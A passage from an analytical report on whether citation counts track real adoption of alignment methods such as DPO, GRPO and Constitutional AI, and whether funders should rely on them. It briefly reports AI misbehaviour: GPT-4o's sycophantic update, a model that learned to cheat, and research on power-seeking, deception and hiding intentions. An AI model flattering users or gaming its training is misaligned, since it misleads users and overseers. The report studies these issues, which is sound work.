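| SimPO | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |

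The products add up to 5. The squared differences add up to 5 for citations and 8 for use, so

ρ = 5 / √(5 × 8) = 0.79

The four tied papers almost certainly had different citation counts. The correlation depends on the missing count for *DeepSeekMath*. It would be 0.89, a close match, if the paper was really second, but 0.22, a weak match, if it was last.

The spring 2026 group has only DPO, Constitutional AI and debate. Debate's exact citation count is unknown, but it is in the hundreds, which is enough to rank it third. The three techniques have the same order by citations as by use, so the rank correlation is 1.

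#### Three changes to the comparison

Dividing citations by age does not change the ranking in the spring 2026 group. *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, appeared on 29 May 2023 and had averaged about 2,700 citations a year by spring 2026. Constitutional AI had averaged about 800 a year and debate fewer than 130. The November 2024 scores already adjust for age more finely than a yearly average would.

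Excluding adoption by the lab that introduced a method doesn't change the ranking either. GRPO and Constitutional AI each lose one developer but keep their ranks. Excluding methods with no reported use leaves only two methods in each group, and without ties, the correlation between two methods' ranks can only be 1 or −1.

| Version | DPO, GRPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO | DPO, Constitutional AI and debate |
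|---|---|---|
| All reported adoption | 0.79 | 1 |
| Citations adjusted for age | 0.79 | 1 |
| Without own-lab adoption | 0.79 | 1 |
| Without methods that have no reported use | 1 (two methods left) | 1 (two methods left) |

The developer counts are minimum figures, and other sources would change them. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of training methods for reasoning models, lists a model from Argilla as trained with ORPO. Counting one developer for ORPO instead of none would lower the correlation for the five methods from 0.79 to 0.73. The survey also lists Microsoft, Nous Research and Amazon as users of DPO. It lists at least two more users of RLHF with PPO, which would move that method ahead of Constitutional AI and GRPO. But the survey's entries need checking. For example, it marks NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model as closed, although NVIDIA released the weights.

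#### Why the result says so little

In the November 2024 group, DPO is the only one of the five methods in the top 40, and the other four tie on citations. The calculation therefore mostly tests whether DPO also has the most developers, and a random pick would be right one time in five. Without DPO, the tie makes it impossible to calculate a correlation. In the spring 2026 group, the three methods can be ranked in six ways, so chance alone would produce a perfect match one time in six.

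We also can't conclude much about all ten methods from these results, because seven of them have no spring 2026 count. If those seven could fall anywhere in the citation order, the correlation for the full table could range from −0.62 to 0.96. The lowest value would require some unlikely counts, such as more citations for inoculation prompting than for DPO.

Complete counts would make the calculation more precise, but they wouldn't make the ten methods representative. Each method is famous, a good example of something, or both. Three are variants or close relatives of DPO, so they are hardly independent cases. Debate is included because people discuss it and nobody is known to use it. Adding five more proposals like debate would weaken or strengthen the correlation, depending on their citation counts. A general estimate would need a rule for choosing methods regardless of their fame or use,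 such as taking every training method presented at a particular conference.

### DPO before and after Zephyr-β

A correlation can't show whether citations lead to use or use leads to citations, but dates can help. DPO has citation counts from three points in time. The earliest, 96 citations on 27 October 2023, comes from a previous edition of the same ranking (Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues, 2023). Zephyr-β, the first well-known model trained with DPO, appeared that same month, so hardly any of those citations can be due to it.

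| Period | New citations | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 27 October 2023 | 96 | 19 |
| 27 October 2023 to 20 November 2024 | 1,929 | 150 |
| 20 November 2024 to spring 2026 | 5,781 | 320–380 |

DPO gained citations about eight times as fast in the year after Zephyr-β as in the five months before it. Some increase was likely anyway, because researchers need time to read a paper, do their own work and publish it.

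Age alone can't explain DPO's rise from 22nd to seventh between October 2023 and November 2024, because two other papers posted in the same week as DPO dropped out of the top 40 over that period. In October 2023, the paper describing RefinedWeb, the collection of web text behind the Falcon models, had 135 citations and ranked ahead of DPO. The other paper, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had 88. Since all three papers were scored against the same week, neither of the other two can have had much more than half of DPO's citations by November 2024.

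Adoption is a plausible explanation for the interest in DPO. The two highest-ranked papers on the November 2024 list were the technical reports for Qwen 2 and Llama 3, models that were both trained with DPO. This gave researchers who worked with either model a reason to read about DPO, and those who trained their own versions a reason to try it.

Adoption can't explain why DPO already ranked 22nd in October 2023, before researchers had a well-known model to copy. They may have been interested in it because it promised to make RLHF simpler. Most likely, this early interest encouraged a few groups to try the method, and their models then brought it a much larger audience. The counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, since they don't show why anyone cited the paper.

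### GRPO before and after DeepSeek-R1

The rankings don't show how citations to *DeepSeekMath*, the GRPO paper, changed after R1 appeared in January 2025, because they give counts only for the top 40 papers and *DeepSeekMath* was not among them. Its absence does show that two months before R1, the paper had been public for most of a year without becoming one of the standout papers of its time.

The developer's obscurity doesn't explain this. Two other DeepSeek papers were in the same top 40. The DeepSeek-Coder paper, posted shortly before *DeepSeekMath*, was 29th with 356 citations, and the DeepSeek-V2 paper was 30th with 152. People who followed DeepSeek's work closely enough to cite those papers could easily have found GRPO.

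Use of the algorithm wasn't enough either. *LLM Post-Training* lists GRPO for DeepSeek's 236-billion-parameter model, which is the size of DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024. So GRPO had helped train a released model more than six months before R1. The change in January 2025 seems to have been that a model trained with GRPO did something other developers badly wanted to reproduce.

Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* says the algorithm became popular mainly through its use in open reasoning models such as R1. In May 2025, Rinesi's *Ten of the ideas, topics, and commonplaces that've been gaining steam* put GRPO first in a list of topics becoming more common in preprints, though Rinesi says the list is not a ranking. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a guide to the papers that followed R1, strongly recommends understanding R1's training recipe first and suggests *DeepSeekMath*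 for background. One way a successful model can bring citations to an older paper is by attracting newcomers who need the older paper's explanation of the algorithm.

These are informed impressions rather than counts. Yearly figures would be better evidence, but many papers gain citations faster in their second year, so even a sharp rise for *DeepSeekMath* in 2025 would have to be compared with the rise for other papers from February 2024.

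### What could connect citations and use

Citations could spread a method by making it easier to find. A company engineer looking for an alternative to PPO might see DPO in the references of ten recent papers, read the original and try it. This would also explain why developers with no connection to a method's inventors adopt it. Google and DeepSeek both reported using versions of Constitutional AI some time after the paper came out, which is consistent with their having learned of it from the literature. But their staff could also have heard about it from Anthropic's announcements, at a conference or from a former colleague.

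Citations are a poor explanation for a lab's adoption of its own technique. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its service for software developers in January 2022, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't submit the InstructGPT paper until 4 March, so its citations can't have persuaded OpenAI to use the method. Similarly, Anthropic reported using inoculation prompting about six weeks after the first papers on it, when they can have had few citations.

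Use could instead lead to citations, as it seems to have done for GRPO. When developers release a strong model, other people have a reason to study how it was trained. The developers also cite the method in their own technical reports, though this adds only a few citations directly. If this were the main connection, citations would lag behind adoption. They would identify the methods that were important two years ago fairly well, but would be a poor guide to what developers are starting to use now. MOPD's rapid spread is consistent with this.

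A third factor, such as a lab's fame, could also increase both citations and use. Other DeepSeek papers are in the top 40 but *DeepSeekMath* is not, which suggests that the effect of fame has limits.

Easy code could have a similar effect, since a method that takes an afternoon to set up is convenient for both a student who needs a baseline and a company that needs a chatbot. But Hugging Face supplies trainers for both DPO and KTO, and only DPO has adopters in the table. Convenient code may have helped DPO, but it can't explain the difference in adoption.

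These explanations can all be true of one method at different times, as they probably were for DPO. Separating their effects would require knowing when each developer first tried DPO and how it heard of the method. Developers rarely publish the date of a first experiment, let alone what prompted it.

### Reuse and citation in scientific software

Reuse is easier to measure in scientific software than in AI training, because programs list the other programs they depend on. A project that needs PyTorch to run usually lists it in its code, whether or not anyone writes a paper about the project. Researchers can therefore count these dependencies and compare the counts with citations.

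Mockus (2026), in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, did this for scientific projects in a near-complete copy of the world's public code. Of 18,247 scientific projects, 2,025 had at least one other project depending on them. Mockus counted the projects that depended on each one and matched the software to papers in two ways:

| How software was matched to a paper | Projects | Rank correlation between reuse and citations | 95% confidence interval |
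|---|---|---|---|
| A paper names the software | 137 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| The software lists the paper or other work to cite | 1,067 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

Both estimates of the correlation are positive, although Mockus says the sign changes depending on how software and papers are matched and treats this as the study's main warning. The second interval lies entirely inside the first, so the two results are compatible with a single weak relationship that the smaller group was too small to detect. Mockus's caution about the matching is still reasonable, because in a separate check against papers in which people had marked the software by hand, the system that linked papers to software found none of the 65 links it should have been able to find.

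The relationship was somewhat stronger in computer science (0.21) than in the natural sciences (0.11). Even at 0.21, citations would be a poor guide to which of two packages more people rely on.

GitHub stars tracked reuse more closely, correlating at 0.36 with the number of dependent projects, but some heavily used software still had few stars. A Cloudflare cryptography library had 150 stars and 9,459 dependents, while the language-processing toolkit NLTK had more than 100 times as many stars and about a fifth as many dependents.

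One reason is that researchers often use software without citing it. Mockus describes a 2016 study by Howison and Bullard of 90 biology articles, in which only 65% mentioned any software and fewer than half of the mentions were formal citations. Software used indirectly, through other software, is even easier to miss. In a 2024 study of biomedical packages by Brown and colleagues, the package isoband ranked in roughly the top 1% for importance to other packages, but no paper in the study mentioned it. Two other packages were each mentioned 2,000 to 3,000 times but ranked below the median for importance.

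Citation counts probably track use better for training methods than for software packages. Installing one package can bring in dozens of others the user has never heard of, but a team that trains a model with DPO has to choose DPO, and will usually name it if it describes the training at all. SFT is probably the closest equivalent to isoband, because it is widely used but too familiar to need a citation.

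The software studies also measure a different kind of use. Mockus counted every public project that depended on a package, including abandoned ones and student exercises, whereas the ten-method table counts only developers that released a model. KTO, for example, might be used in thousands of small experiments and still have no developer in the table.

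## Should citation counts guide which alignment research is done?

Citation counts alone are a poor guide to which alignment research to fund. They can help a funder find methods that many people have tried, but they give almost no information about what one more paper would add. The case for following them rests on three premises:

1. Citations track use: the most cited methods are the ones developers train their models with.
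2. Use tracks safety value: the methods developers choose are the ones that do most to make models safe.
3. Past success shows where further work will help most.

If all three were true, funders and researchers should favour the most cited lines of work. For example, a funder with money for one project would choose another variant of preference training over a study of how AI systems from different companies interact.

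### Citations in funding, training and review

No AI safety funder is known to have chosen between alignment methods by citation counts alone. The closest example is the database that Riedel and Deibel built partly for donors. But citations do factor into some related decisions.

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade universities' research. REF 2021's *Citation data* lists computer science among 11 panels that would use citations to help judge quality. In the previous round, the computing panel had also wanted Google Scholar's counts, but the organisers and Google could not agree on a way to supply them in bulk, according to REF 2014's *Sub-panel 11*. The grades directly inform how much block-grant funding universities receive (REF 2029, 2025), so an alignment paper's citations could have slightly increased its university's funding. However, the panels grade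 finished papers and don't choose what anyone should study next.

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. It tracks its alumni's papers and citations and scores applicants on their publication record. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that this score was the strongest single predictor of later publication in two cohorts, and MATS recommends keeping it. This finding is rather circular, since it shows that people who have published tend to publish again. The citation figures are also hard to compare. One early cohort averaged 41.7 citations and a recent one 2.2, but the recent fellows had only about six months to publish. MATS warns about this and calls publication a narrow outcome. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a survey of former fellows, the most common kind of publication was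 a post on the forum LessWrong, which a citation database may not index.

### How counts can fix a canon

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what alignment researchers mean by "human values". They started from four papers, chosen by their own judgement and because each had more than 1,000 Google Scholar citations. Two were the RLHF papers led by Christiano and by Ouyang, and the other two came from Anthropic. The team then collected 576 papers that cite at least one of the four, sorted them by citation count and kept 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. They call citation count a "weak proxy" for quality and impact.

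Of the 94 papers, 79% never defined or described values, and 82% treated people's preferences as a stand-in for them. Smart and colleagues criticise the field for this narrowness. But all four starting papers are about training models on human preferences, and papers that cite them are more likely than most to be about the same thing. A paper that approached alignment through law or formal proofs, and had no reason to cite RLHF, could not have entered the sample. The 82% therefore describes research that builds on RLHF better than it describes alignment research as a whole.

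Starting from four highly cited papers was reasonable for a study of the dominant approach. It becomes a problem if a funder treats the 94 papers as representative of the whole field, or if the next reviewers start from the same four papers because they now have even more citations.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers may get too little reward for defending AI systems compared with attacking them. Its evidence is the papers cited in 37 reviews and surveys, which raises a similar difficulty because, as the paper acknowledges, these citations may reflect how reviewers present the field rather than how much research exists. A funder should pay for more defences if there are few good ones, but if reviewers are overlooking existing defences, a better review would be cheaper.

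### Do citations track use?

Citation counts should guide the choice of alignment research only loosely. The rank correlation between citations and reported use depends entirely on DPO, and Anthropic was using its document training before there was a publication to cite.

A funder would also need reliable data. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers from five AI companies and six American universities. They found no Anthropic papers in the OpenAlex database, so they collected them from the company's website. The InstructGPT paper still seems to be missing from their data. They report 13,000 citations for that paper and 17,709 for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, so including it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

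A defender of counts could reply that funders don't need an exact ranking. DPO's lead over most other methods is too large for a database error to hide, and a funder deciding which methods deserve well-maintained software or a thorough search for flaws could sensibly start with the most cited. Counts help much less in choosing between two new ideas with 15 citations each, a kind of choice research funders often face.

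### Does use track safety value?

Developers have other reasons to adopt a method. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined which kinds of safety research companies publish and why. The three authors, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024:

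| Area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including RLHF, Constitutional AI and debate | 31 |
| Interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its answers) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
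| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

For each area, Delaney and colleagues asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. RLHF does well on all three. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much more helpful and less likely to damage its owner's reputation. Debate is in the same area but has none of these benefits yet, because it is too undeveloped for current products. Some ways of limiting power-seeking could make a model less valuable, since customers want agents that pursue goals persistently.

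The point about incentives has held up better than the citation counts, which are now out of date and were incomplete at the time. The search missed some of DeepMind's work on interacting systems because of the papers' titles or the order of their authors. Delaney and colleagues also expected research on model organisms to progress slowly without outside money, but Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a model that learned to cheat is an example of such research.

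Strauss and colleagues looked for research on risks that appear once people are using a product, such as persuasion, medical errors and misinformation. They found it in 4% of companies' generative AI papers and 6% of universities'. The study doesn't support the same team's claim, in the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), that 96% of companies' safety research stops before release. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety, and it comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. When the team used two language models to classify the papers on testing and evaluation, roughly 15–35% were classified as dealing substantively with AI in use. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation for the companies' low share, since the universities' share was only slightly higher.

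Commercial success still doesn't guarantee safety. In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that the model had begun to agree with them about everything. The update had done well in trials with users. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt something was off, and that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The AI Disclosures Project blames competition for customers, while Nathan Lambert considers the update an honest technical mistake, but on either account users' approval was a bad measure of safety.

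#### A method that nobody uses protects nobody

A method that no developer uses has no effect on the models people talk to, so funders should care about use. But a method's present value also depends on how much it improves each model it is applied to. Suppose one method is in every model and prevents 2% of harmful answers. Another is in models that give a tenth of all answers, and it prevents 50% of the harmful ones there. If all the models were equally prone to giving harmful answers, the second method would prevent 5% of harmful answers overall, more than twice as many as the first.

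Wide use might also test a method, since millions of conversations would reveal serious failures that users can notice. It is a poor test of whether a model hides its intentions, and published papers seldom provide the missing test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The result is preliminary, because Navaie coded the papers alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8%, and the full study of at least 30 papers is still in progress. The measure is also strict, because other groups usually replicate a result after its publication, when the paper can no longer cite them. The pilot is therefore some evidence that papers are published without an outside check, but weaker evidence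 that nobody ever checks them.

#### Work for future systems

Some alignment research is meant for AI that doesn't exist yet, so present use can't measure its value. RLHF was once in this position. More than four years passed between its use to teach a simulated robot to backflip and its use in InstructGPT. Someone deciding what to fund in 2018 based only on what chatbot developers were using would have rejected RLHF.

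That example relies on hindsight. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is even older, and no language model developer is known to use it. A young idea's lack of users is therefore weak evidence against it and doesn't count in its favor.

Researchers seem to follow what is currently in use. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency mathematically, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Research on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60% as chat models spread. The 2020 percentages match a sample of 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, so they may be very imprecise. The decline in agent foundations was also not necessarily a mistake. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of this work, moved away from it because it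 doubted that results would come in time.

### Does past success show where further work will help?

A funder can pay only for new research, so the value that matters is that of the next paper. This can be low even when the total value of the earlier papers is enormous.

Suppose that a line of research with n papers has a total value of a × ln(n), where a measures how promising the line is. Under this formula each new paper adds less than the one before. Let preference training have 2,000 papers and an a of 100, and let research on interacting AI systems have 20 papers and an a of only 5:

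| | Preference training | Interacting AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Total value so far | 760 | 15 |
| Value of one more paper | 0.05 | 0.24 |

In an example with invented numbers, preference training research has produced about 50 times as much value as research on interacting systems, but the next paper on interacting systems adds about five times as much as the next one on preference training. This result depends on the assumption that returns diminish as papers accumulate. That assumption looks right for variants of DPO, since even after many papers, two controlled comparisons found little or no improvement over the original.

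Avoiding crowded research areas isn't always right. A popular area has shared software, public data and many trained people, which make the next project easier, while a new one may need several papers before it produces anything useful. A funder who avoided preference training in 2022 because so many people were already working on it would have missed DPO, a simplification of RLHF that became one of the most widely adopted methods of the next three years.

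Heavy use of a technique can also make papers that look for its flaws more valuable. If hundreds of millions of people talk to models trained with one method, finding a serious flaw in it could be worth more than inventing a new method. This is a good reason to study widely used techniques, but it favours auditing them and trying to break them over developing another variant.

Delaney and colleagues advise funders to consider what work companies are likely to do anyway, so they don't pay for it twice, and to fund some different approaches. They don't recommend funding whatever has the fewest papers. A topic may be neglected because it is unpromising, and funders also have to consider whether the work could do harm and whether the applicants are well placed to do it.

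### Adoption audits and fuller disclosure

An adoption audit is an alternative to counting citations. It records the methods that developers report using and marks the rest as "unknown". An audit would have recorded Anthropic's document training as soon as the company described it. It would still miss secret use, and it would give every method under development a score of zero. It also measures only use, so it can't correct for developers' commercial reasons for choosing a method.

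Even a simple audit can go wrong if it leaves out some of the relevant work. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 378 publications from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The safety share of Anthropic's research appeared to fall steadily. A reader then pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate blog, which the program had not searched. Another reader objected that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the total is safety.

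More disclosure would help with this. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give regulators, accredited auditors and academics different levels of access to records of how their AI systems behave in use. The records would include each model's version, training methods and known limitations. An auditor could then fill in many of the "unknown" entries. More importantly, the auditor could compare how often models trained in different ways cause problems for real users, which citations and adoption counts can't show.

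Companies have reason not to share such records, which could be used against them in court. Strauss and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that do share them. Publishing the details of a defence can also help attackers get around it. Restricting those details to auditors would reduce this risk, but funders and most researchers would then have to rely on the auditors' conclusions. Even complete records would cover only methods that someone had already used.

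### Expert judgement

Experts can assess an idea before anyone has cited or used it, which is a large advantage over every kind of count. They may also notice things that counts don't measure. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rated fellows on research skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to it. Information from the fellows' applications, which for two of the three cohorts included their publication record, explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in these ratings. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, which is true of only one cohort. The remaining variation could be real ability that a CV doesn't show, a good or bad match between mentor and project, or noise in the ratings.

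Experts also read the same famous papers as everyone else. Smart and colleagues used both citation counts and their own judgement, and arrived at four papers with a similar approach. A panel drawn from one popular line of research may well judge that line the most promising. Choosing reviewers from several lines would help, but it wouldn't make any of them good at predicting which method will work.

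### Direct trials

The most direct approach is to try the methods and measure the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), under Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

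A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which discourages an agent from training for a single test. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another would score 32%, while one that closed 80% on the first and nothing on the second would score zero.

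For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience supplied 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on their methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the checks on general ability. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

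The comparison favored the agents, because their winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't see their results and try again. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with a typical error of three points, the luckiest would appear about eight points better than the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The winning methods did improve results on a test the agents had never seen, so the gains over the untrained models weren't just luck.

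The checks on general ability were fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but the methods passed because the test was too small to rule out chance. A developer would want to know much more about such a loss before using one of these methods in a product.

The trial also offers some evidence on whether to follow the dominant literature. For power-seeking, 95% of the agents' proposals used preference training, mostly DPO. For sycophancy, 98% followed the approach of one earlier paper. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues made the agents discard ideas that another model judged too familiar. The more original methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more original method was much better for power-seeking and worse for sycophancy. Popular methods were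 a good starting point, but an agent that used only those would have missed the better method for power-seeking.

Trials like this are cheap enough to repeat. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid each researcher. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on a simulated safety audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

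A trial can compare methods only on failures that someone already knows how to measure, and a funder who relied on trials would give researchers a new reason to aim at benchmarks. In a real product, the improvements would have to survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Half an hour of training on a small model also could not have shown the value of debate, which is meant for much harder questions.
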